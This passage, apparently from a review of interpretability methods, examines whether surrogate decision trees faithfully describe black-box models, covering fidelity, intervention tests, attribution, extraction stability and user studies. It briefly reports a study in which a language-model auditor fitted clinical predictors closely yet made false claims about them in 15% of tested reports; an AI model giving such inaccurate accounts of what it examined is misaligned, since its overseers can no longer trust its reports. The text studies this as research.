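Bastani and colleagues trained random forests on ten random divisions of a dataset to predict students' grades, on a scale of 0 to 20, from 33 features that included gender. They then extracted a tree from each forest. Grades in other classes and past failures appeared at the top of the trees. Gender appeared in seven of the ten trees, at the fourth or fifth level. They also measured the effect of gender on the forests themselves, as the average prediction for male students minus the average for female students.

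| Forests | Average effect of gender | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Seven whose trees included gender | 0.49 grade points | 0.31 to 0.70 |
| Three whose trees omitted it | 0.25 grade points | 0.11 to 0.32 |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that a tree includes gender when the forest depends on it relatively strongly. The averages support that, but the ranges overlap, and in the three forests whose trees omitted gender, its average effect was still about half that in the others. An auditor who assumed that a forest did not depend on gender because its tree omitted it would have been wrong about those three.

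Fidelity would not have shown the auditor that the tree left out gender. If half the students are male and changing a student's gender shifts the prediction by d, leaving gender out adds d²/4 to the tree's mean squared error. For a shift of a quarter of a grade point (d = 0.25), that is 0.016, while the trees extracted from these forests already had an error of about 0.40.

The effect was measured as a difference between two group averages, which includes differences that come through other features, such as past failures, so it could be above zero even in a forest that ignored gender. The 0.25 therefore shows a gap between male and female students in the forests' predictions, but it isn't conclusive evidence that those three forests used the gender column. To isolate a forest's use of gender, an analyst would flip only the gender entry in each student's record and average the change in prediction.

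The trees were still useful for finding groups to examine in the forest's own predictions. In one tree, 39% of the students reached the split on gender. The forest's predictions for these students had a gender gap of 0.77 points, and the group accounted for about two thirds of the forest's whole gender effect.

### Comparing responses to changes

An *intervention test* changes one feature of an input while holding the others fixed, then compares how much the outputs of f and T change. It needs no access to the model's internals.

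Suppose the tree T disagrees with the model f on a share e₁ of the original inputs and a share e₂ of the changed ones. Then T and f agree both before and after the change for at least 1 − e₁ − e₂ of the inputs. If e₁ is 2% and e₂ is 3%, the tree reproduces the model's response to that change in at least 95% of cases. For the late-fee tree, e₂ is 98% and the bound falls to zero.

If the tree T and the model f agreed on every possible combination of features, they would respond identically to every change, so they would depend on the same features. High fidelity doesn't guarantee this, because the input distribution P puts almost no weight on some combinations, and disagreements there barely lower fidelity.

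Changing one feature can produce a rare but possible case, such as a missed payment without a fee, but it can also produce an impossible one, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The model's output for such a person may reflect arbitrary extrapolation, and failing to copy it doesn't make a tree worse at describing real applicants. Changing one feature at a time can also miss features that matter. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse. If both are adverse, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. The analyst therefore also has to change them together.

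*Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies the same idea to a different kind of explanation. In this study, a language model produces an intermediate structure, such as a record of a program's variables at each step, and then a final answer. The test first checks whether the answer follows from the structure, then edits the structure and checks whether the answer changes to match. Consistency before the edit does not establish that the model used the structure, because it may have reached the same answer by a shortcut from the original question. A drop in consistency after the edit indicates such a shortcut.

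It is worth checking the model directly even when a surrogate fits very well. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, the language model's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976 against the clinical predictors. The language model also reported problems in the predictors, and a program tested 1,089 of these reports by measuring the predictors directly. For a reported jump in risk at some age, for example, it measured whether the average output jumped there. Most reports failed the test, whose criteria were set in advance. Many of the failed reports described real but small steps, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that was not in the predictor. The language model had not simply read these false claims off its surrogates, so they are not surrogate errors as such, but they show that an auditor can describe a model's outputs very closely and still make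 false statements about the model.

### Comparing attributions

A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. An analyst can compute attributions for f and T with the same method and check whether they match. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls this internal faithfulness. A typical score is the average overlap between the two models' k most important features. The review also describes a test that starts from one input, finds a similar input that gets a different answer from each model, and compares the two inputs it found. For an applicant with a missed payment and a fee, removing the missed payment changes f's answer, while removing the fee changes T's.

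The result depends on the attribution method. *Shapley values*, a common choice, are calculated by revealing an applicant's features one at a time, recording how much the expected output changes at each step, and averaging over all possible orders. At each step, the method has to fill in values for the features not yet revealed. It can draw them from all applicants, or only from those who match the applicant on the revealed features.

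If a refusal counts as 1, the average output is 0.2. For an applicant with both a missed payment (A) and a fee (B), if the values come from all applicants, revealing A raises f's expected output from 0.2 to 1, and revealing B does not change it. If the values come from similar applicants, revealing B first raises the expected output from 0.2 to 0.95, because 95% of people with a fee have missed a payment. Revealing A then adds only 0.05. Averaging over both orders gives the figures below.

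| Model | Values drawn from | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | all applicants | 0.80 | 0 |
| T | all applicants | 0 | 0.80 |
| f | similar applicants | 0.425 | 0.375 |
| T | similar applicants | 0.375 | 0.425 |

Drawing from similar applicants keeps the inputs realistic, but it gives B a large share of the credit for outputs that f computes without B. This makes the two models look nearly alike. Only the version that breaks the link between the features reveals the mismatch, and it requires querying f on unusual people.

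An attribution can also be correct by its own definition and still lead to bad advice. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, though neither raises them alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 evenly, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

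Shanklin and colleagues studied explanations of single predictions and found that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. An explanation that names a set of features might mean that those features are enough to produce the output, or that the output would change without them. The general demand for faithfulness doesn't specify which, so they argue that the disagreement is not due to some of the tests being inaccurate. A path in a tree has the same ambiguity. Suppose a model refuses anyone with a missed payment or a bankruptcy, and an applicant has both. The path "missed a payment, so refuse" correctly gives a sufficient condition for refusal, but the applicant would be wrong to infer that a clean payment record would have secured the loan.

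### Inspecting the model's internals

An analyst who has the model, not just its outputs, can answer some questions directly. For example, if none of a forest's splits use gender, the forest cannot respond to it. However, *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes a lack of methods designed specifically to check whether rules extracted from a forest follow its decision process. The usual substitute is to compare rankings of feature importance, which again treats the forest as a black box.

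For a neural network, the analyst has to intervene on the internal values. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* for large networks that take a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Two of these networks, TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, had average accuracies of 85.4% and 86.4% on 49 data sets. Biloš and colleagues proposed a simple rule as a surrogate for each. The surrogate for TabPFNv2 is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the attention each row receives in the network's layer 9. The surrogate for TabICLv2 averages the network's internal representations of the rows in each class and assigns a new row to the class with the nearest average.

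A rule counted as faithful if it passed four tests. Its probabilities had to correlate with the network's at 0.85 or more, its accuracy had to be within three percentage points of the network's, and its kappa with the network had to be at least 0.8. It also had to hold under an intervention that preserved only the parts of the network it named. One of the two rules passed all four tests on 40 of the 49 data sets, and the other on 43.

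Further interventions supported the conclusion that the two networks, despite having nearly the same accuracy, turn their internal values into predictions in different ways. When Biloš and colleagues made TabPFNv2's attention at layer 9 uniform, its accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always choosing the most common class. Applying each network's rule to the other's internal values lowered accuracy by 33 to 40 percentage points. The rules also predicted how each network would fail. For instance, flipping the labels of the rows that get the most attention corrupts a prediction made by vote.

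It is easy to read too much into evidence from inside a model, though. The uniform-attention experiment shows that TabPFNv2 needs layer 9, but later layers may also contribute when there are many classes. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to read some fact from a network's internal values, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that a network can contain information without using it. For example, after Biloš and colleagues disabled part of TabPFNv2's first block, a newly trained probe could still recover the class labels better than chance, but the labels were no longer in a form that the rest of the network could read.

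### A measured gap between outputs and reasons

*Surrogate Fidelity* measured agreement on outputs, responses to interventions and internals for the same models. Its surrogates are existing language models rather than trees, and they were not fitted to the other models' outputs. The aim was to find out whether researchers can learn about a model they can only query by studying one whose internals they can inspect.

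The study compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on four benchmarks, including BoolQ, which has 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. To compare predictions, the researchers took each model's log-odds between the two answers and computed the squared correlation for every pair of models. To compare attributions, they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, recorded how much the log-odds changed, and correlated those changes between models. They also repeated the attribution comparison by deleting single words.

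| BoolQ, median over pairs of models | Predictions (r²) | Attributions (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Deleting words | 0.719 | 0.168 |

Agreement on predictions was higher than agreement on attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons across all the benchmarks and both kinds of deletion. Noise does not explain the low sentence-level figure, because the highest achievable value, estimated from repeated measurements, was at least 0.913. Shuffled attributions scored 0.175.

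Some of the gap comes from how the scores are computed. Most models lean towards "true" when that is the correct answer, so pooling "true" and "false" questions raises the correlation between predictions. This effect cancels out in the deletion scores, which compare a model's outputs on two almost identical prompts. Among questions whose answer was "true", the medians were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. For "false", they were 0.407 and 0.429. On questions that both models got right, attributions agreed more than predictions did. The study therefore shows that a pooled score of 0.72 for predictions can go with a score of 0.45, or 0.17, for responses to deleted text, but it doesn't establish that models always agree more on answers than on reasons.

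Similar internals were not reliable evidence either. Among the five models whose internals the researchers could inspect, the median agreement in how attention was distributed over the prompt was 0.904. But one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's responses to deleted sentences. Agreement was also high for the size of the internal change after a deletion (0.843), but low for its direction relative to the answer (0.201).

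The results also varied by prompt. When the researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o, Qwen correctly picked the sentence that influenced GPT-4o most in 82% of the prompts where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, and in 47% of the others. Random guessing would be correct 29% of the time.

These numbers do not apply to surrogate trees. A tree is fitted to its black box, which should raise agreement on outputs, but ordinary fitting does not train the tree to respond to changes in the same way. An analyst can measure the gap by deleting or altering features and comparing responses, which is as easy for a tree as for a language model.

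### Does an explanation have to follow the computation?

Some researchers consider it a mistake to use a surrogate to find the model's real reasons. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, start from constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory has to fit everything observable but need not be true about what lies behind it. By analogy, a surrogate should reproduce every recorded output of the black box and be revised whenever a new output contradicts it, but it is not meant to describe the model's hidden reasoning.

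In one respect this is a stricter standard than high fidelity. A tree that matches the model on 980 of 1,000 applicants fails it, and the analyst would have to add missed payments to the tree to account for the other 20. But if A and B coincided in every record, a tree using either one would pass. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that surrogates with perfect fidelity can follow different logics. Their remedy is to record more than the model's outputs. In their demonstration, on a network that sorts abalone into three age classes, they also record feature attributions for each observation, and the surrogate's rules may use only the features ranked highest by those attributions.

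An empiricist could also record f's outputs on changed inputs, since those outputs are observable. The late-fee tree would then fail to match them. The dispute is therefore largely about which observations a surrogate should have to match, and less about whether hidden reasons exist.

Another defence compares surrogates with *idealisations*, the deliberate falsehoods in scientific models. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact, yet people still learn something true about gases from it. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses this comparison to answer what he calls the rationalization objection. According to this objection, explanation methods offer rationalisations and not real understanding, because they build a second model that works differently from the original and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher accepts this description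 of the methods but replies that it also fits good scientific models, which do provide understanding. His main example is LIME, which fits a linear model around a single input. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also notes that science has not traditionally demanded strict fidelity to the truth, and sets out to distinguish legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

This defence of idealisation allows a tree to be much simpler than the model, but not to name the wrong cause, so it does not justify the late-fee tree. On Fleisher's account, a useful idealisation leaves out features that make no relevant difference, or sets some aside to bring out a pattern of interest. The late-fee tree leaves out the only feature that affects the model's output and shows an irrelevant one instead. Fleisher also says that if a lender tells an applicant that low income was the reason for a refusal, it had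 better be true that income drove the decision.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds the condition that the user must stay aware of where the explanation departs from the model. A single fidelity score doesn't show where this happens. It can show that the tree differs from the model for 2% of applicants, but it is much more useful to know that they differ whenever the fee and the payment record disagree.

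The opposing view is that an explanation has to track what the model actually computes. One argument for this view is that nobody can try every input. Suppose a model contains a clause that approves any request for exactly $77,777. Thousands of random queries, and a tree fitted to them, would probably miss the clause, but a person reading the code could find it in minutes. If a tree responds as the model does to the changes an analyst has tried, that is evidence but not proof that it would do the same for other changes.

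However, being able to inspect every step of a computation, as we can with the forest of 500 trees, does not by itself explain anything. Páez places the relation between a simple surrogate and its target at the computational level (which output goes with each input), not the algorithmic level (the steps in between). On that view, a tree can reach its answers by different steps from a forest without this being a flaw.

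But the late-fee tree is wrong even at the computational level, because it gives the wrong output whenever an applicant has a late fee without a missed payment, or the reverse. The refused applicant could discover this without following 500 paths through a forest, by querying the model twice more, once with the fee removed and once with the missed payment removed.

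## Would a second extraction give the same tree?

An analyst who repeats the extraction with new queries may get a different tree, even though the black box has not changed. Checking a tree's splits against the model, however, assumes that there is only one tree to check.

### When two splits are nearly tied

Of the same 1,000 borrowers, 50% have neither a late payment nor a new account, 30% have both, 10% have only a late payment, and 10% have only a new account. A different invented black box refuses everyone with both and accepts everyone with neither. Its answer for the others depends on other features, and it refuses 55% of those with only a late payment and 45% of those with only a new account. A split on late payment leaves an average Gini impurity of 0.163, and a split on new account leaves 0.195. The greedy algorithm should therefore choose late payment, which gives the lower impurity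 by 0.032.

However, the algorithm only has a sample. With 1,000 random queries, the measured gap has a standard deviation of about 0.022, so new account scores higher in about 8% of samples. When it does, the rest of the tree changes too, because the algorithm chooses every later split using a different group of borrowers.

Random error in the measured gap shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so halving the gap means that the analyst needs four times as many. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, give the number explicitly:

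$$n > \frac{2 z_\alpha^2 \sigma^2}{d^2}.$$

In this formula, d is the measured gap, σ² is the variance of a single query's contribution to it, and α is the accepted chance that a fresh batch would reverse the order. The factor of 2 accounts for random error in both the original batch and the fresh one. In the lender's example, σ² is about 0.5, and with α at 5% the formula gives these figures.

| Refused with only a late payment / only a new account | Gap | Wrong feature chosen with 1,000 queries | Queries needed |
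|---|---|---|---|
| 55% / 45% | 0.032 | 8% | 2,700 |
| 52.5% / 47.5% | 0.016 | 24% | 10,800 |
| 50.5% / 49.5% | 0.003 | 44% | 271,000 |

A tree fitted to a model's outputs is much easier to make stable than one fitted to real outcomes, because the analyst can generate more training data. A lender with 1,000 past borrowers can't find another 270,000, but it can generate 271,000 artificial applicants and query the black box on all of them.

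Even unlimited queries can't break a true tie between two features. If the black box refuses 60% of the people in each of the two mixed groups, the gap between the features is exactly zero. Fixing the software's random seed would produce the same tree every time, but the choice of feature would still be arbitrary.

The tree also depends on the input distribution. If the 60% refusal rates stay the same, but the queries come from a source in which 12% of applicants have only a late payment and 8% have only a new account, late payment scores 0.013 higher than new account as the root split. If the two percentages are swapped, new account scores higher by the same amount. With enough queries, each source gives the same root every time, but the two sources give different roots for the same black box.

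### Approximation trees

Zhou and Hooker's 2016 method increased the number of queries at a node until a fresh batch was unlikely to reverse the ranking of the best two splits. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou and colleagues developed this into a full procedure with many candidate splits at each node. The candidate thresholds are midpoints between neighbouring values in the original training rows that reach the node, so the list is short and does not depend on the generated queries.

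The measured difference in Gini impurity between the leading split and any rival is approximately normal, so the procedure can calculate the probability that a fresh batch would put the rival ahead. It adds up these probabilities over all the rivals, as in a Bonferroni correction. If 40 rivals each have a 0.5% chance of overtaking the leader, the total is 20%, which is too high for an α of 10%. When the total exceeds α, the procedure enlarges the batch and tests again, discarding rivals that have fallen far behind, up to a cap of 500,000 queries per split in the main experiments.

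Adding the probabilities overstates the risk, because the scores of similar splits, such as income at 39 thousand and at 40 thousand, tend to rise and fall together.

Zhou and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop splitting. It uses an estimate, available for random forests, of how much each output would vary if the forest had been trained on a different sample. The rule generates ten inputs in a node and tests whether the forest's outputs differ by more than this variation would explain. It repeats the test for ten such sets of inputs and averages the p-values. A large average suggests that further splits would only reproduce noise from the forest's training data. In 500 simulated data sets whose true pattern was a single step, the rule allowed the first split in all but three and never allowed another.

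The stopping rule is less useful to an auditor. If the lender's forest has learned a quirk from noise, the quirk still leads to refusals, so a tree describing this particular forest should include it where possible.

### Results on depression screening and COMPAS

The depression data held 836 people's answers to 88 questions and their clinical diagnoses. Zhou and colleagues trained one forest on part of the data and extracted 100 trees from it, each with at most five tests on any path. They then extracted another 100 with a fixed sample, nine times the size of the training set, drawn once at the root. They did the same on seven other data sets. Two trees counted as the same only if every feature and threshold matched.

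| Data set | Different trees in 100 runs, fixed sample | Different trees in 100 runs, adaptive | Runs giving the most common adaptive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression screening | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Climate model crashes | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |

A complete tree of this depth has 31 splits. If each had a 90% chance of recurring, the whole tree would recur about 4% of the time, so most of the splits on the depression data must have been far more reliable than the test required. The adaptive method does better mainly because it makes more queries. Zhou and colleagues expect a fixed sample to do about as well if it is large enough to give every node as many queries.

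The fixed-sample trees and the adaptive trees matched their forests about equally well, at roughly 80% or more. In the 2024 journal version, Zhou and colleagues also varied the cap on queries and found that fidelity and accuracy stayed the same. An analyst therefore can't judge stability from a fidelity score, because a tree that would never recur can score as well as one that recurs in 86 runs out of 100.

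With the most common depression tree, a patient answers at most five of the 88 questions, and the result agrees with the forest's about 90% of the time. Some of the tree's splits needed 500,000 queries, although the data came from only 836 people. A clinic that uses the tree for screening can tolerate some instability, since a different five questions with the same agreement would work equally well. That change of questions would not be acceptable to someone who wants to learn which answers the forest relies on.

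On the COMPAS data, Zhou and colleagues extracted a tree from a forest they had trained to predict reoffending, not from the proprietary score. The tree splits first on whether a defendant has at least three prior offences, then on age. Race appears once, at the fourth level, in a node reached by 918 of the 7,214 defendants, all with three or more priors. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often repeated extractions gave this same tree. Since a change in any split above the node would alter which defendants reach it, the race split in this single tree is weak evidence about how much the forest depends on race.

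### Comparing whole trees

Zhou, Xu and Hooker compare complete trees instead of one split at a time. They generate 100 candidate trees, group those that use the same features in the same positions, and keep the best from each group. They then increase the number of queries until the leading tree would probably come out best again. On mammography data, with trees of depth three, the most common structure appeared in 44% of runs with 1,000 queries and in all 100 runs with this adaptive method. On breast-cancer data, the share rose from 11% to 94%.

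The mammography figures also show that two trees can look different but divide patients into the same groups. Before stabilisation, the four most common structures appeared in 44%, 20%, 18% and 9% of runs. The 44% structure tests for an irregular shape and then for a well-defined margin, and the 18% structure makes these two tests in the reverse order. The tests further down match, and every feature is a yes-or-no question, so both trees divide the patients into the same eight groups. The 20% and 9% structures are another such pair. If trees that group patients the same way are counted as one, 62% of the runs gave one tree and 29% gave another, which differed only in the age band used in one test.

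At a maximum depth of seven on the breast-cancer data, the method added no stability, because too many candidates fitted almost equally well. Generating queries by drawing each feature independently gave more stable trees at depth three, but Zhou, Xu and Hooker point out that the differences this exploits may lie in feature combinations that rarely occur in practice. An analyst could therefore make the trees more stable by making the queries less realistic.

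### How stability grows with the number of queries

To measure stability, Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from their diabetes forest with their own algorithm and ten with the born-again method. For each pair of trees from the same method, they calculated the share of corresponding nodes that had the same feature and threshold.

| Number of queries (n) | Bastani and colleagues | Born-again trees |
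|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Ten times as many queries hardly helped the born-again trees, because so few of their samples reach the deeper nodes. Even with the better method, a third of the nodes still differed at 20,000 queries. This is consistent with the convergence theorem, which does not specify how many queries are needed.

Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, prove a convergence result for single splits that does include a rate. They assume that there is one best split, that the queries are uniformly distributed, and that the search is greedy. The estimated split then approaches the best one, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For a feature that ranges from a to b, they give an approximate 95% interval of

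$$\hat{x} \pm \frac{3(b-a)}{2(n-1)}.$$

If incomes range from 0 to 100,000, a sample of 1,000 queries would locate the threshold to within about 150, and a sample of 10,000 would locate it to within about 15. In a simulation with a single sharp step, the interval contained the true threshold about 95% of the time once n reached 500.

This is much faster than the inverse-square rule, but the theorem covers only the easier problem of where to cut a numerical feature once the algorithm has chosen it, not whether to choose income or age. The proof also treats the black box as a function of one variable, with the others averaged out. Real queries vary in every feature at once, so people with the same income get different outputs, and this scatter can slow the convergence.

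Lu and Lee call it "split oscillation" when several splits are equally good and the estimate has more than one limit. They consider it rare and harmless, because either split is a reasonable choice. Either split does reduce impurity equally well, but a reader who wants to know why the lender refuses people would learn "late payment" from one tree and "new account" from the other.

Their algorithm handles finite samples by repeating the search for each of the upper splits, which are the ones people will read, about 100 times. Each time, it draws a fresh batch of queries and finds the best split. It records how often each feature is chosen and how the chosen thresholds are distributed, then uses the most common result. An ordinary learner grows the rest of the tree. The analyst can publish the tallies beside the splits so that readers see which choices were close.

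In a simulation with two features, the choice of feature was the same every time at eight of the nine splits and 97% of the time at the other. This was an easy test because there were only two features to choose from. Lu and Lee say uniform sampling works well for up to about 20 continuous features and becomes inefficient beyond that.

They also applied the method to two black-box models of Boston house prices, a random forest and a support vector machine, using a dataset of 506 records. The tree for the random forest relied most on the social status of the area, the number of rooms and air pollution. The tree for the support vector machine relied most on social status, crime and the number of rooms. Two splits in the second tree led to branches that contained no actual houses, which can easily happen when uniform queries include combinations of features that don't occur in the housing market.

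Lu and Lee suggest that an estate agent might choose the forest's tree for a client interested in the environment and the other tree for a client worried about safety. Comparing the two may be useful for learning about houses, but each tree describes a different model, so an analyst who has to explain the forest can't substitute the other tree. Similarly, a lender that retrains its black box needs a new surrogate, however stable the old one was.

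### Many trees with nearly equal fidelity

Suppose the lender's analyst makes enough queries to choose late payment every time, even with refusal rates of 50.5% and 49.5%. The extraction is now stable, but the one-split tree on new account still has almost the same fidelity as the one on late payment, 89.9% compared with 90.1%.

Researchers call the full collection of near-best models the *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For trees, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, define it as every tree T up to a given depth for which

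$$C(T) \le (1 + \varepsilon)\,C(T^*),$$

where C is the error rate plus a penalty λ for each leaf, and T\* here is the tree with the lowest C. If the best tree has a 5% error rate, five leaves and a λ of 0.01, its C is 0.10. With ε at 3%, the set then includes every five-leaf tree with an error rate of up to 5.3%. Arslan and colleagues note that with only ten features and a depth of four, the set may contain more than a trillion trees. Some of these will be rearrangements of one another, like the mammography trees, so the number of different explanations is smaller.

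Rerunning an extraction is a poor way to find these alternatives. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) refitted trees to random resamples of the data for as long as its own search method, PRAXIS, ran. On four large data sets, the refits recovered few or none of the near-best trees. Wherever an exact method could list all the near-best trees, PRAXIS found at least 98% of them on average. It took a tenth of a second on a version of the COMPAS data with 44 yes-or-no features.

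These methods usually replace each numerical feature with a few fixed thresholds, which hides some of the variety among the trees. In *ArborEnum*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) instead allowed a cut between any two neighbouring values. As they added thresholds, the set grew, its trees sometimes used more features, and the trees gave conflicting predictions for more people. The important features usually appeared early, but the number of people with conflicting predictions took more thresholds to settle. On census data with over 27,000 possible cuts, the exact search took about 39 hours and an approximate one took about four minutes.

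All three studies fitted trees to true labels, so their counts don't apply to surrogates. But the searches need only a target column, and an analyst could use the black box's outputs for it. The resulting set would contain every small tree that describes the model about equally well on the queried inputs.

If repeated extractions differ because the batches were too small, the remedy is more queries, and until then a single tree supports few conclusions. If many trees remain nearly equally good however many queries the analyst makes, the most common one is a legitimate summary, but the features it uses are partly arbitrary. A feature that appears in nearly all of the near-best trees is a safer finding than one that appears at the root of the most common tree. A feature's absence from that tree means little if other near-best trees include it.

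The trees may also disagree about many individual people even when their fidelity is almost the same. The lender's two one-split trees differ by 0.2 percentage points in fidelity, but they give opposite answers for the 20% of applicants who have a late payment or a new account but not both. Each tree matches the black box for about half of those applicants, because the black box's answer depends on features that neither tree includes.

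## Do surrogate trees help people find faults in a model?

Analysts often extract a tree to look for faults in a model before anyone relies on it. This works only if people can read the tree correctly, if what they read is true of the model, and if the tree shows faults that matter. Research on whether people can read the trees has been more careful than research on whether the trees help them find faults.

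### Can people read the tree?

Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students about two descriptions of their diabetes forest: an extracted tree with 31 nodes and a rule list, a series of if-then rules in which only the first rule that fits a patient applies. The students answered five questions about each description and skipped any they could not work out in a minute or two. One question was whether, according to the description, otherwise healthy patients over 50 who take no medication are at high risk. Another was which patients a stop-smoking programme should target, so the students had to find the part of the tree where smoking changes the prediction.

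On average, the students answered more accurately with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger than the rule list. One question about the rule list required them to see that only the first three rules matter for a patient who takes arthritis medication, because the third rule determines the prediction. Only 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the corresponding question about the tree. For the cart-pole controller, which balances a pole on a moving cart, the difference in accuracy between a 15-node tree and a set of rules was not statistically significant.

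All the students had a background in machine learning, so the results may not carry over to loan officers or patients. The questions also differed slightly between the two descriptions, which may explain some of the gap. Bastani, Bastani and Kim say in *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, a longer account of the diabetes work, that the study measured only comprehension. The students were not asked to judge whether the forest was any good.

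In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) tested 50 non-experts recruited online. The trees were themselves the models, not surrogates, and predicted heart disease. Participants read, as text, either the one rule that applied to a patient or all of the tree's high-risk rules, then marked the features they thought the model used. They made more errors with trees of eight or nine nodes than with trees of five, but their ratings of their own understanding did not change significantly. Lay readers may therefore misread a larger tree without noticing. The larger trees also contained rules that contradicted common medical assumptions, so size may not be the only cause of the errors.

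In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018), tree explanations tended to be more accurate than additive ones, but machine-learning practitioners made better use of the additive ones in a range of tasks.

### Do answers read from the tree hold for the model?

A student who reads the tree correctly can still be wrong about the forest, so Bastani and colleagues checked the trees' answers by querying the black boxes. For a question about a prediction, they took the forest's most common output among generated patients who met the stated condition. For a what-if question, such as whether quitting lowers the risk for smokers over 41, they set smoking to "no" and compared the forest's average output with and without the change.

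They could check four of the five diabetes questions this way. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four, and the rule list's answers matched the forest's on three. On the cart-pole questions, every answer from both descriptions matched the controller's.

The what-if check is an intervention test, so it is stronger evidence than fidelity alone, but it had only four questions. A tree whose answers were right only half the time would still get all four right in 6% of such tests, and the tree beat the rule list by just one question. The answers are also about whole groups of patients, and the forest may treat individuals within a group differently.

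*ReasonX* answers such questions automatically by reasoning over the tree. Applying its answers to the black box requires assuming that the tree has high fidelity. But high fidelity is not enough for what-if questions, since the late-fee tree had 98% fidelity and gave the wrong answer about refunding a fee.

### Faults in forests and a cart-pole controller

In their earlier workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues made a deliberate mistake to see whether the trees would show it. Their breast-cancer data recorded how long the cancer took to return and whether it returned within 24 months. They trained forests to predict the 24-month outcome but left the time to recurrence among the features, even though it determines that outcome. They then extracted a seven-node tree (three tests and four leaves) for each of ten random splits of the data. The time to recurrence appeared in all ten trees and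 was at the root of six.

This fault was easy to expose because a variable that gives away the answer should drive most of the forest's outputs, so even a tiny tree is likely to include it. A ranking of features by importance would probably have exposed it too, but Bastani and colleagues do not report one. They also knew which variable to look for, so although the fault was visible in the tree, the result does not show that an unsuspecting reader would have recognised it.

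They also used trees to study why some neural networks failed to identify the origin of wines. Five networks had F1 scores of at least 0.955, while the others scored at most 0.741. A feature called "chlorides" appeared near the top of almost all the poor networks' trees and in none of the good networks' trees. This is a useful lead, but they did not retrain the networks without the feature to see whether it caused the failures. The same trees split on "alcohol" at values between 574 and 1,000, far too high for the alcohol content of wine. The columns were probably mislabeled, in which case even a perfectly faithful tree would mislead its readers.

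The diabetes forest had a subtler fault. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, one part of the tree predicted low risk for those with any of a few diagnoses, including abdominal pain and a fungal nail infection, and high risk for the rest. A physician told Bastani and colleagues that these diagnoses have no known relationship with diabetes, but that patients who had one had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on reducing their risk. Patients who had not seen a doctor may not have known that they were at risk.

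The records fitted this explanation. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous visit had a higher risk of diabetes than those with one. The forest had learned a real pattern, but a clinic that used its predictions to decide who needs preventive care could withdraw that care from people who were doing well because of it.

A simpler method missed this pattern. When Bastani and colleagues ranked the features by their influence on the whole forest, none of the features in this part of the tree made the top 40. Abdominal pain had almost no correlation with high risk across all patients (0.008), but a negative one (−0.098) among those over 50 with high cholesterol. A ranking over the whole population averages out such an effect, whereas a tree can show it in the group where it occurs. This is the best evidence in these studies that a tree can add something to a simpler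 check. Bastani and colleagues also report that physicians, not the method's developers, discovered the problem. But the pattern was also in the records, so a label tree might have shown it too, and nobody made that comparison.

Comparing trees from two healthcare providers showed that the providers recorded diagnoses differently. The first provider gave 30% of its patients the code for unspecified high cholesterol and only 2% the code for the mixed type. At the second, the figures were 18% and 19%. A forest trained at one provider could therefore make errors on patients from the other. Counting the codes would have revealed the difference in recording without a model.

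The cart-pole trees exposed two asymmetries. The right push should not depend on where the cart is on its track, but the controller's pushes did. Bastani and colleagues suggest that this is because the simulation always starts from a similar position, so that the cart's position and velocity are closely related and the controller can use either one. The controller also treated left and right differently. In the workshop paper, a seven-node tree pushes the cart to the right exactly when

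$$\text{pole velocity} \geq -0.286 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{pole angle} \geq -0.071.$$

The tree pushes the cart right when the velocity is −0.1 and the angle is −0.05. It also pushes right when both signs are reversed, although a symmetric controller would push left. Bastani and colleagues saw in the simulation that the cart initially moves left, so the controller had little experience with the cart moving right.

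This asymmetry might have come from the seven-node tree rather than the controller. However, two of the later study's cart-pole questions were about symmetry, and those answers matched the controller. An engineer could also test for the fault without a tree by giving the controller a state and its mirror image, but would first have to think of checking for symmetry. Bastani and colleagues expect the controller to do worse from other starting positions, but they did not test it there.

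### Shortcuts in network-security models

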